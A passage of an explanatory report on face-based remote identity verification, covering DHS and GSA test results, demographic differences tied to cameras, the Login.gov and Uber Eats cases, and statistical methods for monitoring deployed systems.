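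Thresholds carried over badly to the new data for nine of the 14 systems checked. They were supposed to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000, which the researchers tested with comparisons between random strangers. Even after some allowance for differences between data sets, four systems had at least three times as many false matches as expected, and five had at most a third as many. A bank that relies on the vendor's threshold could get a much weaker or much stricter system than it intended.

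The FMR was about ten times higher when the impostor was of the same gender and race as the victim and close in age. Ten of the 14 systems were too permissive in these cases. Yevgeniy Sirotin, the facility's technical director, suggested that operators with no demographic data to test with aim for an FMR ten times lower than the one they want.

The second trial gave similar results for lookalikes. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that lookalikes increased false matches elevenfold on the median system, and that only seven of 16 systems kept these false matches to an acceptable level. Vendors' results varied widely. Three systems rejected more than half of genuine users, which Sirotin thought might be a configuration problem. Paravision, a US vendor, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, according to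 Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

The rise from one fully successful system to five may not reflect progress, because the two trials had different rules. In 2024 a system could fail for having fewer false matches than expected, and two systems missed full marks for that reason alone. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* sets out the later pass marks, which only put upper limits on errors. The second trial also had 1,632 volunteers and the same three phone models, so it may have reused most of the earlier images. Reusing them would make the comparison between years fairer, but the second trial would then add little evidence about new phones.

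### Documents and liveness in the same trials

Document validation did worst. In 2024 the researchers photographed 1,000 real and 1,000 fake state identity cards with several types of phone and tested 12 systems. Accuracy depended on both the phone and the state that issued the card. They published no detailed results, but recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that limit in its identity rules.

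Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives figures for the seven systems in the second trial, which used cards from Maryland and California and fakes from a Homeland Security laboratory. One system rejected only 0.6% of real cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of real cards and accepted over 10% of fakes, so a fake was more than three times as likely to pass as a real card. This probably comes from a fault in the set-up, but it would be just as harmful in a live service. Cards from two states are also a small sample of the documents a national bank has to accept.

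The 2024 PAD test involved 661 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, depending on the product and phone. Active systems made errors with 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over, which is worrying for a pension office whose customers are all in the older group. The researchers found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone.

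Passive systems appeared to do better than active ones, but their test was easier. Volunteers had to operate the active systems themselves, while the passive systems processed pictures that staff had already collected in good light. In a later experiment by Howard and colleagues, only four of nine passive systems passed without this help, which shows how much it matters.

In the second trial the BPCER limit rose from 3% to 5%, so again the pass counts aren't comparable. The active system from the French company Idemia met all the minimum requirements with a BPCER of 4.8%, which would have failed the year before. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive PAD systems accepted enough genuine users, but only one, from Paravision, also caught enough attacks. It missed 1.7% of them, with a BPCER below 0.5%.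 This is good evidence that a detector can be both convenient and secure, but that most vendors haven't achieved this. It also makes the missing attack data in the lighting experiment a more serious gap.

### Putting the components together

SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) combines the results of the 2024 trial. Across 3,024 combinations of document validation, face matching and PAD, the median accepted only 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and convenience.

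The 46% calls for caution because SAIC presumably calculated the combined rates from each track's results and didn't watch people go through 3,024 complete checks. The tracks used different groups of volunteers, and 3,024 is 12 × 12 × 21, which fits 12 document validators, the 12 matchers that could compare selfies with documents, and 21 PAD systems. If SAIC treated the errors as independent, the calculated acceptance rate is probably too low.

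The median also covers every possible pairing, including components too poor for any sensible company to buy. SAIC cites a General Services Administration study in which five complete systems had a median acceptance rate of 85%. That is nearly twice as high, but still bad if the service is the only way to claim a benefit. SAIC's statement is partly an advertisement for the testing it sells, but its central point is reasonable. A component that works in one set-up may not work in another, and few buyers could pick a good combination from the vendors' own figures.

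### Skin tone depends on the camera

The Maryland facility has also tested cameras at unattended stations where people pass through quickly. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) examined 11 commercial capture systems from a 2018 trial in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. According to Sirotin and Vemury (2021), when a single algorithm matched images from all 11 systems, same-person scores were higher for people with lighter faces, but the size of the effect depended on the capture system.

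Statisticians call this an interaction. In a simplified form, the same-person score with camera $c$ is

$$s = a_c + b_c L$$

where $L$ is the lightness of the face and $b_c$ is the extra score for each unit of lightness. If the matcher simply handled dark skin badly whatever the picture looked like, $b_c$ should be about the same for every camera. It wasn't, so at least part of the disadvantage arises when the camera takes the picture.

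In the score model from earlier, suppose lighter-skinned applicants have a mean score of 7 on any camera, while darker-skinned applicants have a mean score of 6.8 on a good camera and 6 on a poor one. With the threshold at 3.72, the FNMR for darker-skinned applicants is 0.1% on the good camera and 1.1% on the poor one. Replacing the poor camera with the good one would therefore remove about nine-tenths of their false rejections without any change to the verification model.

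Sirotin and Vemury then looked at 148 combinations of cameras and algorithms, with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. For each combination, they started with eight factors that might explain the scores, including age, height, eyewear, self-reported race and measured face lightness. They then used a statistical procedure to keep only the factors that improved the fit of a statistical model. Lightness remained in 61% of these models and race in 6%, and every model that kept race also kept lightness.

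This doesn't prove that race has no effect of its own. Race and skin lightness are correlated, and when two explanations overlap, the procedure tends to drop the cruder one. Race is the cruder one here, because a handful of categories carries less information than a measured scale of skin lightness. The evidence from swapping cameras is stronger because the matcher stayed the same.

Skin lightness is hard to measure from a photo because a face can look dark due to either the skin or the exposure, so the facility also measures skin directly. In a May 2019 test described in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), researchers photographed 345 people with nine devices and also measured their skin with a calibrated instrument made for that purpose.

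Sirotin and Vemury found other effects that come more from the photo than from the person. Taller people had lower scores, probably because of the camera's height, which is mostly not a problem with a hand-held phone. Men had higher scores than women in 46% of the models when the reference photos came from earlier days. That share fell by more than half with reference photos from the same day, so changes in appearance over time are a likely cause. The difference between men and women matters more than the height effect for a bank that compares selfies with old licences.

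### Better cameras or better models

The best systems at the facility's 2021 trial identified more than 98% of people in every demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. The median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin. A system can evidently work well for every group, though these results don't show whether the best ones did so more because of their cameras or their algorithms.

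An airport that controls its gates should probably improve the images it captures first, because no model can recover the true texture of a cheek that the sensor recorded as uniform black. Sirotin and Vemury recommend adjusting the light and the camera position, and checking the camera's dynamic range, which is how well it records very dark and very bright areas in the same image.

A bank can't replace its customers' phones, but its app can set the exposure for the face instead of a bright window behind it, use the screen to light the face, or ask the applicant to move. The bank can also look for a face matcher that stays accurate when exposure is imperfect. This could help even when there is an interaction between skin tone and camera, because two algorithms may lose different amounts of accuracy on the same underexposed photo.

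Software alone can also cause the problem. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* quotes John Howard, a scientist at the facility, who warned developers not to use the popular open-source library OpenCV to find faces in public applications. He said it showed almost ten times the level of skin-tone bias and missed darker-skinned faces much more often. If an app uses that detector, an applicant might not reach the comparison step even with a better phone.

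These findings concern people whom a system wrongly rejects. NIST finds higher false match rates in some populations even with good portraits, so better cameras would do little to reduce them. Sirotin and Vemury do not establish how picture quality affects the similarity scores between photos of different people.

### What volunteers can and cannot show

Tests with volunteers showed that system C fails in dim light mainly on two of the three phones, which no stored collection of border photos could have shown. These tests can also measure how long a system takes and how satisfied users are. In the second trial, Idemia's active system took 23 seconds on average, and 93% of users were satisfied with it.

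However, the experiment used only three phones, all fairly expensive models that went on sale in 2022. Howard and colleagues note that applicants may use any of thousands of models, each with its own camera and image processing. System C's BPCER ranged from 4% to 66% across the three phones tested, so these results are a poor basis for guessing its rate on a cheap phone or on this year's iPhone. They do give good reason to test more phones.

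The volunteers were people willing to come to a laboratory in Maryland for money, and they had somebody nearby to help if they got stuck. Real applicants may be ill, in a hurry, or unable to read English well. But they can often try again, whereas the lighting experiment counted each picture once. Scenario tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people eventually get through.

These results come from one facility, so its lamps, capture app and attack props affect all of them. Much of the work also comes from the same small group of researchers. A buyer can't look up a product, because the published results use aliases and vendors tend to identify themselves when they have done well. Four of the five vendors that met every matching goal in the second trial have identified themselves. A bank considering one of the other eleven has to ask the vendor for its alias or run its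 own test.

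## Evidence from systems in use

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other federal agencies, has tested identity checks on people's own phones and in their own surroundings. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report the results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. They class it as a scenario test because nobody was applying for anything, but it comes closer to real use than the Maryland trials. The researchers also knew which participants were genuine.

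### Five services on people's own phones

GSA recruited participants between August 2023 and April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels, and 3,991 people completed all the checks. They came from across the country and its territories so that the study would cover most state and territorial identity cards. Each person photographed a card and took a selfie for each of five commercial services, in random order. A rejection counted as an error whether it came from a poor picture, the document check, liveness detection or the face comparison.

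The table uses the study's aliases for the services. A group is outside the bounds if its rejection rate differs from the service's overall rate by more than chance would easily explain.

| Service | Genuine users rejected | Bounds for each group | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
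| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black, and darkest skin tones (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

(The paper prints Hedgehog's upper bound as 63.1%, but 53.1 plus the stated margin of 8.2 is 61.3.)

Even the best service rejected about one genuine person in ten, but a service could reject nearly 14% while just meeting the benchmark for each component. Three of the five services use face-matching algorithms that NIST has tested. Whichever three they are, at least one of them rejected 14.6% or more, so using a tested algorithm does not guarantee that most applicants will get through the whole process.

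The study doesn't show which component failed, and it has no results for fraud. GSA ran some known fraudulent transactions to discourage vendors from accepting everybody, but Fatima and colleagues left these out of the analysis. Marmot may therefore be the most accurate service or only the most lenient.

Fatima and colleagues argue that an error rate above 10% has to be weighed against the alternatives. Going to an office is less convenient, and questions about a birth date or social security number are easier for fraudsters to answer. This comparison is fair for people who can reach an office, but less reassuring for those who can't.

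### Which group differences were significant

The study compared 13 groups, defined by race or ethnicity, gender, age and self-reported skin tone. With 13 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly half. To avoid this, the researchers drew a new sample of participants at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and did so 1,000 times for each service. Each time, they recorded the largest change in any group's rejection rate. The 97.5th percentile of these largest changes is the margin $M$. If $\hat\pi$ is the service's overall rejection rate and $\hat\pi_g$ the rate in group $g$, they call the service inequitable for that group when

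$$|\hat\pi_g - \hat\pi| > M$$

Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of both Black participants and participants with the darkest skin tones, compared with 15.8% overall. These are probably one finding, since many participants are in both groups. Wombat rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, compared with 14.6% overall.

Staying within the bounds doesn't show that a service treats everyone equally. Badger's margin is 7.9 percentage points in each direction. If it had rejected 7% of one half of the participants and 21.6% of the other, both halves would have been within the bounds and Badger would have counted as equitable. The single margin has to be wide enough for the smallest groups, so it can miss real differences between large ones such as men and women. Only 576 people reported the darkest skin tones, and three other services had rejection rates for them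 close to the upper bound. A larger sample might well have put some of those rates outside it.

The test also doesn't show what causes the differences it finds. Suppose a service rejects 12% of people with newer phones and 30% of people with older ones, whatever their race. If 20% of white participants and 60% of Black participants have older phones, it rejects 15.6% of the white participants and 22.8% of the Black ones. Black participants are harmed whatever the cause, but better image capture on old phones would remove this gap, and retraining the face matcher on more Black faces might not. Differences in ID cards could also produce a gap, because the Homeland Security trials found that errors depend on the issuing state as well as the phone. GSA's platform recorded each phone's camera resolution and operating system, so someone with access to the data could check the effect of phones.

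Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) describes GSA's published figures as preliminary. GSA's *Equity study on remote identity proofing* promised a final report in fiscal year 2025 on the causes of the errors, but GSA does not appear to have published it. The wider study also covered methods that don't use faces, such as checking who owns a phone account, so its full results would allow a comparison between these methods and face-based ones.

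### Login.gov

GSA had a practical reason to run the study, since it operates Login.gov, a service with more than 100 million users that handles sign-in and identity checks for federal websites. In 2022 it decided not to use face matching on Login.gov. Its equity plan, quoted in Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*, said that major commercial products had disproportionately high false rejection rates for Black people. GSA attributed this to the racial make-up of the training data. NIST's results suggest that photography is at least as likely a cause of false rejections, so better training data alone might not have solved the problem.

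A GSA director told FedScoop that the agency would not use face matching until a rigorous review gave it confidence that it could do so without harming vulnerable people. But without face matching, Login.gov fell short of the NIST standard for remote identity checks, and a watchdog reported in 2023 that GSA officials had misled other agencies for years about whether it complied.

GSA then changed course, and by October 2024 Login.gov was offering to compare a live selfie with the photo on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov’s persistent technical issues*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that GSA completed its pilot and then offered remote checks to all users. At GAO's recommendation, GSA also set up a process for recording the pilot's lessons.

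When Nextgov/FCW asked about the uneven results in the Fatima study, a GSA spokesperson replied that Login.gov's vendor had one of the best-performing algorithms in NIST's tests. That answer is relevant to the face matcher, but the study's high rejection rates were for complete services. Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing* reports that the contract terms also set a limit for face comparison, a false non-match rate of 1% or lower. A contractor could meet that limit and still reject 15% of genuine people because of the document check or a badly designed camera screen. Rejection rates for real Login.gov users, broken down by phone and type of document, would be more useful, but they don't appear to be public.

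### Courier selfies at Uber Eats

Login.gov checks a person's identity once, or at most occasionally, whereas Uber Eats checks its UK couriers repeatedly. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* says that Uber introduced the real-time check as a safety feature to satisfy its UK licensing requirements, and that couriers who don't pass it can't get work.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire, started in November 2019, before the company introduced its identity checks. The checks began in March 2020 and used Microsoft software, according to HR Magazine's *Uber Eats driver wins payout for racially biased AI checks*. Manjang had repeated trouble with them, and Uber removed him from the platform in 2021, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The commission, which is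 Britain's equality regulator, and a couriers' union paid for his case.

Manjang filed a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. The union argued that the number of selfies Uber demanded amounted to racial harassment. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that in 2022 the judge refused Uber's request to throw out the claim, and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) reports that the case also involved some human error, which Uber said had nothing to do with Manjang's race.

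The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, eight months before the final hearing. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* says that Uber had reinstated Manjang and he was still working there. It is unclear whether Uber changed the software or its threshold. HR Magazine wrongly reported that a tribunal had ruled the checks discriminatory. As BCLP points out, the settlement meant that no tribunal would test whether the software was racially biased.

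Repeated checks can turn a modest difference in error rates into a much larger difference in outcomes. Suppose a company checks each courier once a day for 250 days and suspends anyone who fails on three days in a row. (Uber's actual rule may be quite different.) If failures are independent, a courier with an FNMR of 1% has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being suspended during the year, while a courier with an FNMR of 20% has about an 80% chance. The second courier is 20 times as likely to fail a check but more than 3,000 times as likely to be suspended. A system's average FNMR could still be about 1% if only a few couriers had rates as high as 20%, so the average is a poor guide to who will be suspended.

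### The same software in different organisations

Manjang's case may have involved both domain shift, in the images, and institutional shift, in how Uber used the results. Ho and colleagues say that developers seem to train most commonly on photos from the internet, where the light is good and people usually know they are being photographed. A courier's selfie outside a restaurant at night is unlike those photos. Uber's practices may also have mattered, such as how many failed checks led to a suspension and whether anyone looked properly at the photos first. The case settled without a hearing, so there is no way to tell how much each kind of shift contributed.

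Police searches are their clearest example of institutional shift. Amazon recommended that police use a 99% confidence threshold with its Rekognition software, but one sheriff's office said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

Ho and colleagues also describe research on how people use automated advice. Some users ignore it because they don't trust the system or think they know better. Others trust it too much, even in experiments where the system's output was random. Still others accept the advice only when it confirms their prejudices, which could make a small bias in the software worse.

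Human review of rejections helps less when staff defer to the software. Suppose two banks use Wombat and each has 1,000 genuine applicants, of whom the service rejects 146. The first bank treats rejections as final, so it turns away all 146. The second sends rejected applicants to trained staff, who clear four in five, so it turns away only about 29. If the staff defer to the software and clear only one in five, the bank turns away about 117, even though it can truthfully say that a person reviews every rejection.

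The Federation of American Scientists warns that having staff check the software's decisions is not sufficient, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors tend to occur in hard cases. This applies most to lookalikes. Human review should help more with capture problems, such as glare on a licence, because staff can ask for another photo.

The federation also describes a retail case with the opposite error. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged customers, whom staff confronted and sometimes expelled. Federal regulators later banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. They noted higher false-positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and inadequate safeguards before the launch. The federation blames poor photos,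 poor staff training and the choice to put the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods as well.

The Rite Aid case provides field evidence of false matches, which verification services rarely can. A customer whom a guard wrongly stops knows that something has gone wrong, but when a bank accepts an impostor, the customer being impersonated may not find out for months. Rite Aid's error rates don't apply to identity verification, however, because its system searched a database.

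### People missing from the records

Suppose 1,000 people start an identity check. A hundred give up before taking a selfie, the service rejects 150, and the remaining 750 pass. The operator's report will probably give a rejection rate of 16.7%, which is 150 out of the 900 who finished. But the service failed 25% of the people who started if everyone was genuine, and none of them if all 250 who didn't pass were fraudsters.

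Knowing roughly how many attempts were fraudulent narrows this range a lot. If everyone who passed was genuine and no more than 50 of the others were fraudsters, between 21% and 25% of genuine people did not get through. The reported 16.7% is below this range because it leaves out the people who gave up. In this example, counting those people matters more than knowing the exact number of fraudulent attempts.

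Fatima and colleagues have the same problem in their data, because they excluded people who quit before finishing all five services. They say this may underestimate the errors, since those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. They don't report how many quit. If 1,000 did, and half of them would have failed with Marmot, its rejection rate among everyone who started would be about 18% instead of 10.5%. On the other hand, participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again, whereas some real applicants would pass on a second attempt.

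People who can't use the camera screen may barely appear in these figures. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examined the identity checks that blind and low-vision people go through in US government services, using 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 people. If an app takes a picture only once it detects a centred face, a blind applicant who can't tell where their face is on the screen might never submit a picture. The operator's records would then contain only a session that ended early, with no rejected selfie or face comparison. This kind of sample is good for finding such barriers but can't show how common they are, because people who write about a problem online or volunteer for an interview about it are more likely than others to have had one.

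Complaints have a similar weakness. Forty complaints in a month could mean 400 wrongful rejections if one in ten wrongly rejected people complains, or 4,000 if one in a hundred does. That share also depends on what is at stake. A courier who loses his income has a strong reason to complain, and Manjang had a union and a regulator to pay for his case. Someone who can't open a second savings account will probably just go to another bank. Complaints may also rise after a news story about bias, even if the software hasn't changed.

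An operator that keeps the images and scores can use a single complaint to prove that a certain phone or card can cause a failure. To find out how often such failures happen, the operator needs to establish which rejected users were genuine.

### Where field results and controlled tests agree

In the 2024 Homeland Security trial, the median false non-match rate was about 0.2% once a system had embeddings from both photos, whereas the median service in the GSA study rejected 14.6% of genuine people. The two figures are compatible because many failures in the Homeland Security trial happened before any face comparison, when systems couldn't process the document portrait. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* quotes a Homeland Security official who called the error rates in the department's tests "quite large". Poor document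 photos are also a likely cause of many of the GSA rejections, though only a breakdown by component could confirm it.

Both kinds of test also suggest that differences between demographic groups depend on the product. Biometric Update reports that the better face matchers in the Homeland Security trial had consistent accuracy across phones and demographic groups. In the GSA study, only Dingo had a clearly higher rejection rate for Black participants. Whether or not a test finds bias in one service, the result is therefore weak evidence about another.

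Wombat's low rejection rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants may mean that its face matcher gives higher scores to all pairs of Asian faces, as many algorithms in NIST's tests did with East Asian strangers. If so, Wombat would be more likely to accept genuine Asian applicants, but also impostors who use another Asian person's licence. The document check or the phones could equally explain the low rate. GSA could test whether the matcher is responsible by using it to compare selfies from some Asian participants with cards from others.

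## How a deployed system is monitored

Often nobody tells the operator when a phone maker changes its camera software or fraudsters find a new kind of mask. Some warning signs appear in the records within minutes, but the operator can't calculate an error rate until someone has established who the applicants really were.

### What the records show at once

Each session produces scores, a retry count and a record of the step at which the applicant stopped. The app usually also records the phone model, software versions and document type.

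| Question | Visible at once | Needs confirmed identities |
|---|---|---|
| Do genuine people fail the face comparison? | Share of scores below or just above the threshold | False non-match rate (FNMR) |
| Do strangers pass it? | Scores between different applicants' images | False match rate (FMR) for real impostors |
| Does liveness detection work? | Share of sessions it rejects | BPCER and APCER |
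| Can people finish? | Retries and completion by phone model | Share of dropouts who were genuine |

The completion rate for each phone model is probably the most useful early signal, because it includes people who gave up before taking a selfie. If the rate on one model falls from 85% to 60% after an app update while the rejection rate stays level, the camera screen is a likely cause. Operators also need to record the software version and threshold for every session, because otherwise they can't tell a vendor's update from a change in the applicants.

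### Finding out who was genuine

The FMR is much easier to measure than the FNMR, because the operator can pair one customer's selfie with another's document portrait. With 60,000 customers there are about 3.6 billion such pairs. Staff should look at the pairs that match, since some will be the same person with two accounts. Random pairs understate the risk from a thief who picks a suitable victim, so the operator should also pair people of the same sex and similar age.

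These comparisons reuse sensitive data. EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so an operator in the EU needs a legal basis for the extra use. NIST requires explicit consent to collect and use biometrics, and says real users must be free to refuse to take part in performance assessments. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make the sample less representative.

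To estimate the false non-match rate (FNMR), the operator depends on rejected people later proving their identity at a branch or on a call with trained staff, but many never come back. Missed impostors take longer to find. NIST requires providers to notify the applicant at a validated address or phone number, with instructions for anyone who didn't apply. If a victim replies, the operator can confirm a false acceptance, perhaps weeks later.

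Reviewing only some cases biases the results, because the reviewed cases differ from the rest. Suppose 10,000 people reach the face comparison and the system rejects 400. Of these, 150 ask for help, and staff confirm that 135 are genuine. The other 250 leave. If everyone who passed was genuine, the false non-match rate is between 1.4% and 3.9%, depending on how many of the 250 were genuine. If 90% of them were, as in the reviewed group, the rate is 3.6%, but this is probably too high because impostors have good reason to avoid staff. Following up a random sample of the 250 would narrow the range, although some of them won't answer.

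The same problem can make fraud look rarer than it is. Suppose staff review all 5,000 sessions that a fraud rule flags, out of 100,000, and find 60 attacks. If they also review a random 1% of the other 95,000 and find two more attacks, each of those two stands for 100. The estimate is then 260 attacks instead of 60. In general, if $r_i$ is the chance that staff review session $i$ and $a_i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, the estimate is a sum over the reviewed sessions:

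$$\hat A = \sum_{i} \frac{a_i}{r_i}$$

The estimate is right on average only if every session has some chance of review and staff can recognise the attacks they review. It is also imprecise here because the random sample contained only two attacks, so the number of attacks among the unflagged sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720.

### A drift test, step by step

Confirmed answers arrive slowly, so operators also test whether the scores themselves have changed. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice. The operator first saves the scores from a reference period when the system worked well, then collects scores from a recent period. For every possible score $s$, the test compares the share of old scores at or below $s$ with the share of new ones. Its statistic is the largest difference:

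$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s) \right|$$

With $n$ old scores and $m$ new ones, a difference is significant at the 5% level if

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 10,000 scores in each period, the limit for $D$ is 0.019. In the earlier score model, genuine applicants have a mean score of 7, or 6 in poor light, and the threshold is 3.72. If poor light starts to affect one applicant in ten, $D$ is about 0.038, so the test will almost always raise an alarm.

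It would usually miss a more harmful change. If a faulty camera update gives 1% of applicants a mean score of 3, about three-quarters of them fail and the overall FNMR rises from 0.05% to 0.82%. But $D$ is only about 0.01, because 99% of the scores are the same as before. Counting rejections would easily reveal the change, since they would rise from about 5 to 82 in 10,000.

With very large samples, the test can raise an alarm over a change too small to matter. With a million scores in each period, the limit on $D$ is 0.0019, and a fall of 0.005 in everyone's mean score exceeds it on average. That fall would raise the FNMR from 0.052% to 0.053%, which no operator needs to act on. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) compares the same-person scores of people whom a gender classifier always labelled correctly with those of people it mislabelled at least once.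 For women, the two curves look much alike on a chart, but the test found a significant difference. An operator should therefore check the size of $D$ and which scores have changed, as well as whether the test raised an alarm.

### Scores close to the threshold

Counting the scores just above the threshold can give an earlier warning than counting rejections. In the score model, about 1.1% of genuine applicants score within one unit above the threshold. If everyone's mean score drops by half a unit, that share rises to 3.5%, while the FNMR rises from 0.05% to 0.27%. In a service with 1,000 genuine sessions a day, these narrow passes would rise from about 11 to 35 a day, and rejections from about one every two days to three a day. The increase in rejections would take longer to distinguish from chance.

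A fall in session scores may also mean that there are more impostors. The offline comparisons between strangers can help narrow down the cause. If their scores have fallen too, the vendor may have changed the score scale, or a new camera may be affecting all pairs. If they haven't, the more likely causes are worse selfies, older reference photos or more fraud, and staff need to look at some of the sessions to tell which.

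### Measuring image quality

ISO/IEC 29794-5 is the international standard for measuring the quality of face images. Its measures include an overall quality score and separate measures of features such as sharpness, even lighting, head pose and whether the eyes are open. The free software Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ) calculates these measures. *TS 119 461* (2025), the identity-proofing standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), mentions the ISO standard only as a possible future reference. However, it already requires providers to assess lighting, reflections and sharpness, and to ask for another try if an image is unsuitable.

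The separate measures are more useful for monitoring than the overall score. If sharpness falls on one phone while pose and lighting stay the same, the app may have stopped focusing on the face. If lighting gets worse on every phone in November, the cause is probably the season. The operator can apply the same two-sample test to each measure, but should test selfies and document portraits separately because a fault in either can lower the match score.

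Quality readings give reasonable early warning of changes in the FNMR but poor warning of changes in the FMR, which NIST finds to differ between groups even in good portraits. They can also miss changes that affect only liveness detection, such as stronger skin smoothing on a phone. Quality measures may be less reliable for some groups, particularly if developers based the measures on the results of a biased face matcher. A fall in measured quality needs checking against what happened to the applicants.

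### One bad phone among many

A system's overall rejection rate can stay almost the same while the system fails badly on one phone model. For example, a service might handle 20,000 sessions a week and normally reject 3% of them. One phone model accounts for 200 of those sessions, and its rejection rate rises to 30% after an update.

| | Rejections in a normal week | Rejections after the update |
|---|---|---|
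| This phone model, 200 sessions | 6 | 60 |
| All phones, 20,000 sessions | 600 | 654 |

Chance alone often moves the weekly total of rejections by 25 or more, and changes in fraud move it further, so 654 could look like a slightly bad week. A jump from six rejections to sixty on one phone is easy to see if someone checks that phone's count separately.

Checking 500 phone models at a 5% significance level will produce up to 25 alarms a week by chance. Staff who have to investigate that many false alarms will soon stop taking them seriously. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, which gives 0.01% for each phone model. A model with 200 sessions then needs 18 rejections to raise an alarm, compared with 11 before. The model with 60 rejections still raises one, but a model whose rejection rate has doubled to 6% would have about 12 rejections and usually go unnoticed.

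Operators can recover some of this lost sensitivity by grouping phones that share a camera or software version, or by combining several weeks of data. They can also respond to a first alarm by testing that phone model on fresh sessions, which involves only one check. Combining phone model with age, document type and region produces thousands of small groups, so it makes sense to choose the most plausible combinations in advance.

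### Estimating errors without labels

Several methods try to estimate the error rate from unlabelled scores, and all of them need some assumption about how the new data relate to the old. In average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, the operator uses labelled old data to choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of cases below it equals the known error rate. On the old data, correct answers fall below the cut-off and errors fall above it in equal numbers, so they cancel out. The share of new cases below the same cut-off is the estimated new error rate.

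In a face comparison, confidence could be the distance between the score and the threshold. In the score model, 0.05% of genuine pairs fail, so the confidence cut-off is set at 0.137, because 0.05% of genuine scores lie within that distance of the threshold. If poor light lowers everyone's mean score from 7 to 6, 0.82% of genuine scores fall within the cut-off, so the estimated FNMR is 0.82%. The actual FNMR is 1.13%, so the estimate is too low but still useful as a warning.

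The method fails when the system makes errors with scores far from the threshold. Suppose the app crops a bystander's face instead of the applicant's in 1% of sessions. Those comparisons score around 0, so the method counts them as correct rejections of strangers. It still estimates that the system rejects about 0.05% of genuine people, when the true rate is 1.05%.

Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, point out that general methods for estimating accuracy without labels were not tested at FMRs well below 1%, where face matchers operate. They propose a method for faces called SPE-FR. It treats the scores of all pairs as a mixture of two distributions:

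$$p(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\,p_1(s)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of scores for pairs of strangers, $p_1$ is the distribution for same-person pairs, and $\gamma$ is the share of same-person pairs. The method fits both curves and $\gamma$ to the scores, and also gives a range of uncertainty. The FMR is the area under $p_0$ above the threshold, and the FNMR is the area under $p_1$ below it.

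Normal curves fit the tails of real scores badly, so the researchers used curves that allow heavier tails and a different spread on each side. The resulting error estimates were much closer to the measured error curves on two public collections of faces. In one test, the researchers deliberately biased a face model by training it without any African identities. From the scores alone, SPE-FR correctly detected that the model was less accurate on African faces than on those of other groups.

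That result is encouraging, but live sessions are harder. The test collections contained many photos of the same people, which supplied both genuine and impostor pairs. In a bank's sessions, nearly every pair is genuine, and the few impostors may be siblings or lookalikes rather than random strangers. The operator can add known stranger pairs from its offline comparisons, but it can't tell from these how many of the low scores came from genuine people with bad photos.

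In the score model, if impostors have a mean score of 0 and make up 0.1% of sessions, a session that scores 2 has a 97% chance of coming from an impostor. If 1% of genuine applicants have the faulty phone camera, and their mean score is 3, that chance falls to about 2%. A mixture model whose curve for genuine applicants doesn't account for the faulty camera would wrongly indicate a wave of fraud.

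In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) searched the web for photos of named celebrities and athletes and used the names as rough labels, knowing that many results would show somebody else. Five commercial face services then scored the pairs of photos found under each name. The method assumes that the largest group of photos that match one another shows the named person, and it combines the services' answers by majority vote.

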